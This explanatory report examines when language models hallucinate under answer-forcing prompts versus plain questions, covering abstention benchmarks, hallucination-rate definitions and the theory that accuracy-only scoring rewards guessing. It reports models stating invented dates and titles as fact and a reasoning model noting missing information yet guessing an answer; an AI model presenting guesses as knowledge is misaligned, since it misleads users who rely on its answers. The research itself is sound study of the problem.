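# Hallucination under answer-forcing prompts, and when language models abstain instead

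## What is an answer-forcing prompt, and what is it compared with?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software around it picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies this way, and some of what they write is plausible but false. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. How often they appear depends partly on the prompt, the text that the user types. A model that replies "I don't know" to a plain question may invent a date when the user insists on one, or when the question assumes an event that never happened. An answer-forcing prompt makes "I don't know" less likely in either of these ways. This report compares hallucinations under such prompts with those that appear when the user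 asks a plain question.

### Words that follow from other words

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write the probability of a whole text as a product, with one factor for each word given all the words before it:

$$P(\text{text}) = P(x_1) \times P(x_2 \mid x_1) \times P(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \times \cdots$$

Here *x*₁ is the first word, *x*₂ the second and so on, and the upright bar means "given".

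The prompt comes before the reply, so the probability of each word in the reply depends on the prompt. "Priming" here means only that earlier text makes some continuations likelier than others. Psychologists use the same word for an effect in people, whose response to one thing shifts after they have met another, but nothing here assumes that language models share that mechanism. In the sense used here, priming occurs in every reply, true or false. Saying that it caused a hallucination therefore adds little until someone specifies which words in the prompt had that effect and what the model would have written without them.

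The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, developers fit the model to huge amounts of text. The resulting model may complete "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" with an invented date, because dates follow such words whether or not that birthday was in the training text. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually train it on example replies, then adjust it towards the replies that people (or a second model standing in for them) prefer. This changes the probabilities but not the word-by-word procedure, and it can make "I don't know" a likely reply to certain questions.

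### Hallucination, abstention and refusal

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) briefly defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". It is more useful here to define a hallucination slightly more widely, as a plausible false *or unsupported* statement that a model presents as fact. This includes lucky guesses. A model that picks a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries, and a test will mark that answer correct even though the model had no more basis for it than for the others.

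A chatbot can give a wrong answer even when the user doesn't press it for one. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" and all three answered incorrectly. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another gave the name of an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

Any of the three could have abstained instead. Abstention means declining to give a definite answer because knowledge is missing or the question is faulty. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of this behaviour, tells its automatic grader to count "I don't know", "I am not sure" and replies that point out a problem in the question as abstentions. A reply that answers the question as written, without enough caveats, does not count. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses a broader definition that includes a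 model's refusal to help with something harmful. The narrower definition is better here, because a model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may know the full answer, so its refusal is no evidence about what it knows.

The line between answering and abstaining is still not always clear. Wen and colleagues use the term "partial abstention" for cases such as a reply that combines a statement that the model can't answer with a guess at the answer. An abstention can also contain a hallucination. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested models on more than 60,000 invented terms and names. They checked 64 of the abstaining replies by hand and found that 11 (17.2%) contained false or made-up information about something related.

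### Not knowing and not being able to know

A model may abstain on a factual question because it lacks the fact or because nobody could answer from the information given. The question is unanswerable only in the second case. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinction between knowledge that one model lacks and knowledge that no human has. It also describes a category in between, prompt-sensitive knowledge, where the model gives the right answer a high enough probability under some wordings of the question but not others. By this definition, a model lacks a fact only if *no* wording brings it out. Tests try only a handful of wordings, so a wrong answer or an "I don't know" is weaker evidence than it looks that the model lacks the fact.

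A question can have an answer even if every model fails on it. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested models from several families on a bank of answerable questions about rarely mentioned facts. Each model did not know between 67% and 93% of the facts, depending on the language, and the models mostly failed on the same ones. For any two families, 75% to 91% of the facts that at least one did not know were unknown to both.

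Models may have trouble telling invented things from rare but real ones, and they seem to treat the two similarly. When Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on each, the two rates rose and fell together across 64 test settings (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation between invented and common things was only 0.31.

### One question in five wordings

Suppose that Harriet Tolley, a schoolteacher in the 1850s, opened one school, and that only one local newspaper printed its opening date. Many real people from history are as little documented. A user could ask about Tolley in any of these ways.

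| Wording | Does it imply that an answer exists? | Does it require one? |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you know whether Harriet Tolley opened a school?" | Hardly; it leaves open whether there was a school | No; "no, I don't" is a complete reply |
| "When did Harriet Tolley open her school?" | Yes, and truly: there was a school, and so a date | No, though a date is the expected reply |
| "When did Harriet Tolley open her school? If you don't know, say so." | Yes, as above | No, and it says as much |
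| "When did Harriet Tolley open her second school?" | Yes, but falsely: there was no second school | No; the right reply is a correction |
| "When did Harriet Tolley open her school? Reply with the date only." | Yes, and truly | Yes; the format has no room for "I don't know" |

A hallucination in reply to any of the first three wordings is a spontaneous hallucination. The first wording makes "no" easy to say. The second is a neutral prompt, a plain question with no false presupposition, no demand for an answer and no invitation to abstain. The third gives the model explicit permission to abstain. The last two wordings are answer-forcing. One contains a false presupposition (many papers say "false premise"), something untrue that the question takes for granted. The other makes an answer demand, an instruction or format that leaves no room for "I don't know".

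The second and fourth wordings differ by only one word. The fourth is answer-forcing because of a fact about Harriet Tolley, which a model whose training data doesn't include her name cannot infer from the sentence. If she had opened no school, the second wording would also contain a false presupposition.

Plain questions also carry presuppositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives a standard definition from the logicians Belnap and Steel, in which a question presupposes a statement if that statement has to be true for the question to have a true answer. Denying the statement ("she only opened one") is a corrective answer, which most theorists do not count as a direct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists names among the expressions that presuppose their bearer exists, and explains that such presuppositions usually survive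 when a statement becomes a question. So even the first wording presupposes that Harriet Tolley existed.

Linguists disagree about whether every "who", "what" or "when" question presupposes an answer or only suggests one. Eilam and Lai, in *Sorting Out the Implications of Questions*, argue that it depends on the question word. "No one" is a good reply to "Who bought the book?", but "Never" is an odd reply to "When did John buy that book?". If they are right, "when" questions put more pressure on the listener to give an answer than "who" questions do, and tests of factual recall often ask for dates.

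Sorting prompts therefore requires a rule for which presuppositions count. The rubric in *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) counts only "nontrivial" ones. "When did the CEO admit the fraud?" has one, because it assumes a fraud and an admission, while "Who wrote Pride and Prejudice?" does not, because it assumes only that the book exists. By that standard, the plain question about Harriet Tolley's school would probably count as loaded, even though everything it assumes is true. The definition of a neutral prompt used here is more lenient and excludes only *false* presuppositions. The drawback is that "spontaneous" becomes a matter of degree, since a neutral "when" question still implies that there is a date.

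### Two ways to force an answer

An answer demand and a false presupposition can each lead a model to invent the same date, but we can distinguish them with simple arithmetic.

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and an abstention earns nothing. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is better than nothing only when

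$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, the probability of being right above which answering scores better than abstaining. It is 50% with a penalty of 1 point, 75% with 3 points, and 90% with 9 points. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state the penalty in the prompt, and they treat "make your best guess if unsure" as the case where *L* is zero. The threshold is then also zero, so any guess scores better than abstaining. An answer demand lowers the threshold but leaves the model's chance of being right about Harriet Tolley's school at, say, 30%. An ordinary prompt states no penalty, so the threshold depends on the habits the model acquired in post-training.

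A false presupposition can raise a model's estimate of *p*, the chance that its answer is right. A date for the second school can be right only if there was a second school, so *p* is the chance that the school existed multiplied by the chance of getting its date right if it did. If the chance of getting the date right is 60%, a model with no particular reason to believe in a second school might put the chance that it existed at 10%, which makes *p* 6%, well below a 50% threshold. But people rarely ask when a second school opened unless there was one, so the question is itself a kind of evidence. If the model takes the wording at face value and raises 10% to 95%, *p* becomes 57%, and giving a date now looks worthwhile even though the penalty for error hasn't changed.

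These numbers are made up, and a language model need not do any such calculation. The arithmetic still leads to a prediction that experiments can test. Adding "say so if you don't know" should undo much of the effect of demanding an answer. It should help less when the model treats a false premise as true, because the model then doesn't detect that anything is missing.

Prompts can also combine a false presupposition with a demand. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) words each claim at five levels: the first asks about it neutrally, the second expresses a tentative belief in it, the third assumes it outright, typically mentioning supporting evidence, the fourth asks for an article in its favour, and the fifth insists on one with citations. The scale shows that pressure comes in degrees, but when the claim is false, the top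 levels contain both a false presupposition and a demand, so a rise in errors there cannot be attributed to either one alone.

A prompt can, however, ask for brevity without forcing an answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 specialist questions. Its prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, asks for "JUST the answer" with no explanation, but also tells the model to say so if it does not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Errors under this prompt therefore count as spontaneous.

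### Counting the replies

Most experiments sort replies into correct (*C*), wrong (*W*) and abstained (*A*). Their shares are *C*/*N*, *W*/*N* and *A*/*N*, where *N* is the number of questions. Accuracy on attempted questions is *C*/(*C* + *W*). A model that answers only one easy question in a thousand can score 100% on this measure. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) advises reading this accuracy only alongside coverage, the share of questions that the model attempted.

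The numerator of a "hallucination rate" is always some count of wrong or invented answers, but the denominator differs between benchmarks. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* divides by all questions. Jackson and colleagues divide by all replies that were not fully correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers, which they grade separately. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants' memory, divides by the replies it grades as incorrect, which can include refusals. Dividing by attempted questions gives the error rate among answers.

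OpenAI's published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much the choice matters. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | *W*/*N* | 26% | 75% |
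| attempted questions | *W*/(*C* + *W*) | 54% | 76% |
| replies that were not correct | *W*/(*W* + *A*) | 33% | 99% |

The older model is about three times as bad as the newer one on the first and third measures. The gap is much smaller on the second measure, because the newer model's advantage comes mostly from abstaining more often.

A low hallucination rate can also mislead. Jackson and colleagues report a rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of the lower rates in their test, with 16% of questions answered correctly. The 26% is a share of the 84% of questions the model did not answer correctly, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, more than it got right. Jung and Gonen use the simplest definition, the share of all replies that do not abstain. This works for their questions about invented things, which have no correct answer, but would make no sense on SimpleQA, where answers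 can be correct.

None of these measures counts false abstentions, where the model declined a question it could have answered correctly. To count them, an experimenter has to ask the same question again and require an answer.

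## When do models say they do not know without being told to?

How often a model abstains depends on what information is missing. Chatbots seldom name a host for the 2050 Olympics, because nobody has chosen one, but some will make up information missing from a maths problem and then solve it. The broadest comparison of such cases is *AbstentionBench*, which researchers at Meta published in 2025. They tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. They added an instruction to abstain in only one experiment.

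Their main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model did abstain. A model with 70% recall gives a definite answer to three in ten of the questions it should have declined, queried or corrected. Another language model graded the replies, and it agreed with human graders on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. The grader could see a label showing whether each question called for abstention. It was warned that the label might be unreliable, but seeing it could still have biased the verdicts in the models' favour.

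### Six kinds of gap

The Meta researchers sorted their questions into six kinds and give exact results on each for one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This model has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| What is missing | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date information | The current audience score of a television series | 95% |
| The user's meaning | "when is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?" | 82% |
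| An answer that anyone has | "Which country will host 2050 Olympics?" | 79% |
| An objective answer | "Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor?" | 73% |
| Part of the context | Which of two students wants to study science, when the text gives no hint | 69% |
| A true premise | "When did George Orwell write 'The Adventures of Tom Sawyer'?" | 53% |

Models are most reliable at saying they do not know when questions are about the future or unsolved problems. They did almost perfectly on one set of these questions, and the researchers describe unknown answers as the exception to a general weakness in abstaining. The wording probably helps, since a date decades away strongly suggests that nobody knows the answer.

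The 95% recall for recent events is less reliable. When the researchers drew a smaller sample of 100 questions from each set, recall for recent events fell to 74%, while recall for every other kind of question changed by no more than 8 points. A good reply to a question about recent events can be formulaic. Qwen 2.5 32B, a Chinese model that had the best average recall in the test, began its reply about the television series by giving the date of its own last update. On a similar question, about which president had most recently lost a bid for re-election, OLMo 7B, a small open model, named Hillary Clinton, who has never been president. On the set about changing facts, the more accurate models tended to abstain less.

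When a question is unclear, the model can easily avoid answering by asking what the user meant. Qwen replied to the basketball question by asking which team "we" referred to.

Missing context is harder, and results vary widely between question sets. The researchers made some of these questions by deleting all but the final sentence of ordinary maths and science problems. One problem became "How many bolts in total does it take?" Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of the primary-school maths problems shortened this way, 70% of the more advanced maths problems and 53% of the graduate-level science problems.

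The format may explain part of that difference. The primary-school problems were open-ended, while the other two sets listed possible answers. A list of options mildly pressures a model to answer, because it implies that one of them is right. For example, s1.1, a model trained to reason at length, received a question about a sliding ladder that left out the ladder's length. It wrote several times in its working that the length was missing, then tried to work backwards from the options and finally picked one. The models did worst, with recall close to zero, on multiple-choice medical questions from which the researchers had removed every detail about the patient. These sets differ in subject and difficulty as well as format, so the comparison can't show how much the options contributed.

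The bottom row of the table needs separate treatment because its question about *Tom Sawyer* contains a false presupposition, which makes it answer-forcing. A later section covers such questions in detail.

The models rarely abstained when they should have answered. On most sets, nearly all abstentions were on questions that called for one. The usual failure of these models was therefore answering too readily.

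### Unfamiliar and invented names

Another kind of gap is a name that rarely appeared in a model's training data. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on people, businesses, paintings and other things drawn at random from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. They favoured the less common types so that famous people would not dominate the test.

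Their prompt for the actor Robin Williams calls for an overview of about 200 words that "must include key details such as occupation, place of birth, and children". Replying that a name is unfamiliar therefore goes against the request.

An automatic filter first compares the reply with a description of the person or thing. If the reply seems to describe something else, it counts as a hallucination and scores zero. Otherwise, a fact check gives the reply one point for each of the three requested facts it gets right. The filter agreed with human judgement 79% of the time, and the fact check 88%. An abstention gets one point, the same as a reply with one correct fact.

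Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, a Google model of similar size, both reached an accuracy of 38.80%. Llama hallucinated 30.00% of the time and Gemma 58.67%, because Llama abstained more. If the accuracy figure includes points for abstaining, Llama recalled fewer facts than Gemma and matched its score by abstaining more often. Either way, ranking the two models by accuracy would not show that Gemma hallucinated about twice as often. Some models in the test declined to answer about half the questions, even though the prompt pressed them to write.

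Jung and Gonen found that abstention rates for invented and rare names rise and fall together, which suggests that a model cautious about obscure people will also be cautious about people who never existed. The finding also fits evidence, described in a later section, that declining is the default inside some models until a familiar name suppresses it.

The default can fail completely. The Meta researchers gave OLMo 7B four unrelated words, "doable computer circle forest". The model treated them as the name of a real technology, abbreviated it to DCCF and explained its purpose.

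### Familiar subjects, missing facts

Many questions concern something the model has read about but ask for a detail it never learned. The familiar name gives no sign that the detail is missing. Jackson and colleagues test this with specialist questions that all have a definite answer. Their prompt permits abstaining, so the test measures how well models use that permission, which is slightly easier than abstaining unprompted.

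In November 2025 most models used that permission badly, and only three of 36 gave more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and Grok 4 shared the best accuracy, 39%. Their hallucination rates, the share of the remaining questions that they answered wrongly, were 81% and 64%. GPT-5 was therefore wrong on about 49% of all questions and Grok 4 on about 39%. Models rarely declined as often as in the test of random names. One declined 58% of the questions, and no other declined more than 35%.

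Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that runs the test, replaced it in October 2026. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a new set of 3,000 questions. The firm dropped questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but most models score lower on the new one, so the change of questions is unlikely to explain why the top score has risen so much.

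Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy, with 79% of questions right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Different models have the lowest hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon are lowest at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, which has fewer than 2 billion parameters, at 8%.

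The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads here too, with 67. It got 79% of the questions right, so about 12% of its answers were wrong, and the remaining 9% or so were abstentions and partly correct answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, or 12 of the 21% it did not get fully right.

The most knowledgeable model in the test still answers wrongly on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. A model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate because accuracy depends on how much it knows, while the hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard for the original questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy, 57%, but was not among the three models with the lowest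 hallucination rates. It did not answer the other 43 of every 100 questions correctly. With the same accuracy, its hallucination rate would have been 93% if it had answered 40 of those 43 wrongly and declined three, or 7% if it had answered three wrongly and declined 40.

The measure can also make a model at the top of the table look more prone to hallucination when it learns something. If Claude Fable 5.2 learned one more fact per hundred questions and gave a right answer where it had abstained, it would still give 12 wrong answers, but out of 20 questions that it did not get right instead of 21. Its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%.

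The low figures are just as easy to misread. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that the Google model hallucinates "4.2% of the time". The model gave wrong answers to a smaller share of *all* questions, because the rate excludes the questions the model got right.

Which of these two models is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that Gemini 4 Carbon gets 60% of the questions right. A hallucination rate of 4% would then mean wrong answers on 1.6% of all questions. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 67 points to about 58. If a wrong answer subtracts three times as much, Gemini 4 Carbon leads by about 55 points to 43. The same reversal would occur at any accuracy close to 60%.

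### What training changes

Pretrained models usually abstain less reliably than the assistants built from them. In the Meta test, the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 44%, against 66% for the assistant version. For Llama 3.1 70B, recall rose from 49% to 64%.

Some stages of post-training increase abstention more than others. The Meta researchers tested Tülu 3, a family of assistants built on Llama 3.1 whose developers released a copy after each stage. In the smaller Tülu model, abstention recall was 43% after training on example replies, rose to 53% after training on people's preferences between replies, and slipped to 51% after a last stage that rewarded answers a program could check. The larger model went from 57% to 67% and then 66%. On questions with missing context, however, post-training made the smaller model abstain *less* than the pretrained one, and most of the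 drop came from the training on example replies. The researchers suspect that the examples included too few such questions. Part of Tülu's training data also came from the same source as some of the test questions, which may have inflated its scores on the other kinds of question.

The small drop after the last stage led the researchers to look at reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering. They compared two such models with the ordinary assistants each was built from.

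| Ordinary assistant | Recall | Reasoning model made from it | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71% | s1.1 32B | 43% |

*AbstentionBench* reports this as an average fall of 24%. The averages in the table show that this means 24 percentage points, or about a third of the ordinary assistants' abstentions. Both reasoning models were among the best at answering but among the worst at abstaining. Abstention also fell in maths and science, where reasoning training is supposed to help most.

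When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention recall stayed level on one set of maths problems and fell on another. Its reasoning often included doubts that its final answer left out. When asked about the bolts, it wrote that it needed more context, then assumed the question was about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

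The reward may explain this. If training rewards correct answers and never penalises wrong ones, the confidence threshold for answering is zero and guessing is always the better strategy. The Meta researchers suggest something similar. But their test may have exaggerated the effect, because they ended s1.1's working by inserting the words "Final Answer:" and letting the model continue from there. The label prompts an answer much as "reply with the date only" does, and they describe no such addition for the ordinary assistants. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of training with that of a mild answer demand. The Tülu comparison avoided this problem and found a loss of only one or two points, though its last stage of training was much narrower than a full course of reasoning training.

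Not all reasoning models share the weakness. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a recall of 66%, close to the 69% of GPT-4o, the company's ordinary assistant. All the models in the Meta study date from 2024 or early 2025, so it describes an earlier generation. Recent scores on factual questions are more encouraging. In the current test by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 77%, 78% and 79% of the questions correctly at its three highest effort settings. Its net scores are 64, 65 and 67, which means it answers about 13%, 13% and 12% wrongly. Extra effort added right answers without adding wrong ones. But these questions have known answers, so the result doesn't show that today's reasoning models notice when part of a problem is missing.

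Instructions can recover some of the lost abstentions. In the one experiment that asked for abstention, the Meta researchers wrote a long system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. They told the model not to guess when there was too little evidence, and to query any question that was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. Recall rose in both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant increase in needless abstentions. The researchers doubt that such a prompt gives a model any new ability to reason about uncertainty. If they are right, the models could already detect some of the faulty questions they had been answering, and the prompt only made them more willing to abstain. The prompt also described almost exactly the kinds of question in the test, so it might work less well on kinds of question it does not list. Developers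 can instead train models to abstain, as a later section explains.

Making the model larger does much less. Llama 3.1's recall was 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues found that larger models answered more factual questions correctly but did not reliably hallucinate less on the rest.

Very small models can even have some of the lowest hallucination rates. On another leaderboard for the original questions, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that small stores few specialist facts, so it can reach such a rate only by declining nearly every question, which makes it safe but not very useful. A larger model stores more facts and needs to abstain less often, but whether it abstains when it should depends largely on its post-training and on whether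 the question makes the gap in its knowledge easy to detect.

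## Why do models make things up when the prompt does not push them?

In May 2025 Adam Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, the same question three times: "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." OpenAI, where Kalai works, reported that the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. The prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it, so the replies were spontaneous hallucinations. The researchers also asked a plainer question, the title of Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007, and all the titles and years were wrong.

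Neither prompt pressed for an answer, so the explanation has to start with how developers build the models. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces models that make such errors, and that the usual way of scoring models then rewards them for guessing.

### Writing is at least as hard as judging

False statements in the training text are one source of false output. The pretraining argument excludes this source by assuming that the text contains no errors. A model fitted to such text will still write some falsehoods, because writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones.

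The proof turns the writer into a judge. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a valid set *V* and an error set *E*. They then imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the language the model is learning, and half are errors picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The judge's mistakes set a minimum for the writer's:

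$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{err}_{\text{judge}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

In this formula, err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err with the subscript "judge" is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong. The fraction |*V*|/|*E*| is usually small. A person's birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model writes the statements that the judge accepts and how often those statements really occur.

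Suppose, for example, that 100 people's birthdays come up equally often, and that a model has learned 80 of them and never seen the other 20. It gives each of the 80 true statements a probability of 1%. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads 1% evenly over 365 dates, so each date gets 1/36,500. There are 36,400 possible errors (364 for each person), so the cut-off is 1/36,400, and every statement about the 20 unknown people falls just below it. The judge therefore rejects 20 of the 100 true statements. True statements make up half the test, so the judge gets 10% of the test wrong. Doubling that gives 20%, subtracting |*V*|/|*E*| lowers it by 0.3 points, and δ is zero, so the model must err at least 19.7% of the time. Its actual error rate is 19.9%, because a fifth of its statements are about the unknown people, and almost all of those give the wrong date.

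A model that imitates the language faithfully must account for the 20%, so it will mention unfamiliar people's birthdays as often as the language does, whether or not it has learned the dates. This argument does not depend on a prompt. OpenAI's version of the paper warns against blaming hallucinations on badly chosen openings such as "Adam Kalai was born on", because the errors come from fitting a model to the language as a whole. A prompt can still determine which gap in the model's knowledge comes up.

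### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can run the judge's test on a real model's entire training text, but there is a shortcut for facts without a pattern. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed it to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. If a fifth of the butterflies in a net belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is also about a fifth. In the same way, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once estimates how often a new example will contain a fact missing from the training text.

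Kalai and colleagues turn this share, *s*, into a second bound. For *N* training examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s \;-\; \frac{2}{|E|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

In this formula, |*E*| is the number of wrong answers to a single question, which is 364 for a birthday. If the number varies between questions, |*E*| is the smallest. Kalai and colleagues prove the bound in their supplement. A birthday that is missing from the training data cannot have influenced the model, so they treat the date as if it were picked at random after training. The judge can then do no better than chance on it, whatever the training method.

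Their example is a training set in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once. A pretrained model should then get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound depends on the amount of data. With a billion examples, the two small terms lower it by roughly one percentage point, to 19%. With a million, they lower it by more than 12 points. The bound is not useful for the capitals of countries, which all appear many times, and models rarely get those wrong.

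The bound uses once-seen facts only as a stand-in for facts that never appeared in the training data. It does not claim that models get the once-seen facts themselves wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe an ideal calibrated model that memorises everything it sees, including each fact it sees once, and still errs at very nearly the rate *s* because it has to guess the rest. Real models also forget. A model might not know the opening date of Harriet Tolley's school, which was printed in one newspaper, either because the newspaper was missing from the training data or because the model failed to retain the date.

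The result assumes, for simplicity, that the training text has no errors, that each fact is written in only one way, and that the answers follow no pattern a model could learn. It also assumes that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text. If users ask about obscure people more often than the text mentions them, or if the text contains errors, the true rate should be higher than the bound.

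Some hallucinations have other causes. Chatbots have often invented references to books and articles, even though real references tend to appear in many places, so few of them should be facts seen only once in training. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. Some miscounting also comes from a poor fit between model and task. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

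### Why an assistant can escape the bound

Both bounds subtract δ, so they constrain a model only if it is calibrated. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. The bounds require a weaker form of calibration, in which what the model writes matches what the language contains at a single cut-off.

Pretraining pushes models towards this match. Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability on statements the judge accepts, but those statements make up only 80% of the language. Scaling their probabilities down slightly would improve its predictions, so training can still improve the model. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals how steeply the training loss (the error score that pretraining minimises) changes as one scales these probabilities up or down. At a minimum of this loss, δ is zero, provided the model is flexible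 enough to make such an adjustment.

Post-training can break the match. Suppose it teaches the model with 80 known birthdays to write "I don't know" about the other 20 people. The model now makes no errors. The judge still rejects the 20 true dates, so the doubled term is still 20%. But the model now puts all its probability on accepted statements (the 80 dates and "I don't know"), which had only an 80% share in the original language. δ is therefore 20 points, which cancels the bound. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) work through the extreme case of a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. It never hallucinates, and its δ is close to 1.

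Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. A calibrated model would abstain as often as the writers of that text did, but the writers had different gaps in their knowledge. For example, someone who writes an obituary knows the date of birth, so the model would learn to give a date even when it doesn't know the right one.

OpenAI therefore calls hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. Its counterexample is a system that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that seems to contradict this, showing that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. But they define hallucination as any mismatch with the true answer,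 so the two results are compatible if "I don't know" counts as a mismatch.

### Testing the theory on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the once-seen bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of once-seen facts increased from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The rate could stay below the once-seen share without breaking the bound because miscalibration also rose.

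They then trained four small language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. They separately measured false statements in biographies that the models wrote freely and wrong completions of prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". Training on data with fewer facts that appeared only once reduced both kinds of error.

The theory also implies that a model can hallucinate less by becoming *worse* calibrated, and Miao and Kearns tested this. Late in the training of the smallest T5 model, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose and free-form hallucination fell by about 40%, while errors on the prompted completions stayed roughly level. They think the model had become more likely to write about facts it had learned well. This remedy may do little for a chatbot, because a model asked about Harriet Tolley can't write about Einstein instead.

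The result also varied by model type. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition *increased* hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. The experiments support the predicted direction of the effect, but only in small models and on artificial data. PNAS published the study in February 2026 and lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, presumably Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who first proved the bound in 2024. Testing the bound on a commercial chatbot would be harder because, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, researchers can estimate both the unseen share of facts and miscalibration only indirectly.

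### Why guessing pays

Many assistants still guess, even though post-training can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, abstaining never maximises the expected score, however uncertain the model is.

Abstaining always scores zero. The question has a finite number of plausible answers and at least one of them is right, so their chances of being right add up to at least 1. At least one answer must therefore have a chance above zero, and giving it scores higher on average than abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday has a higher average score than abstaining, although 364 of every 365 such guesses are wrong.

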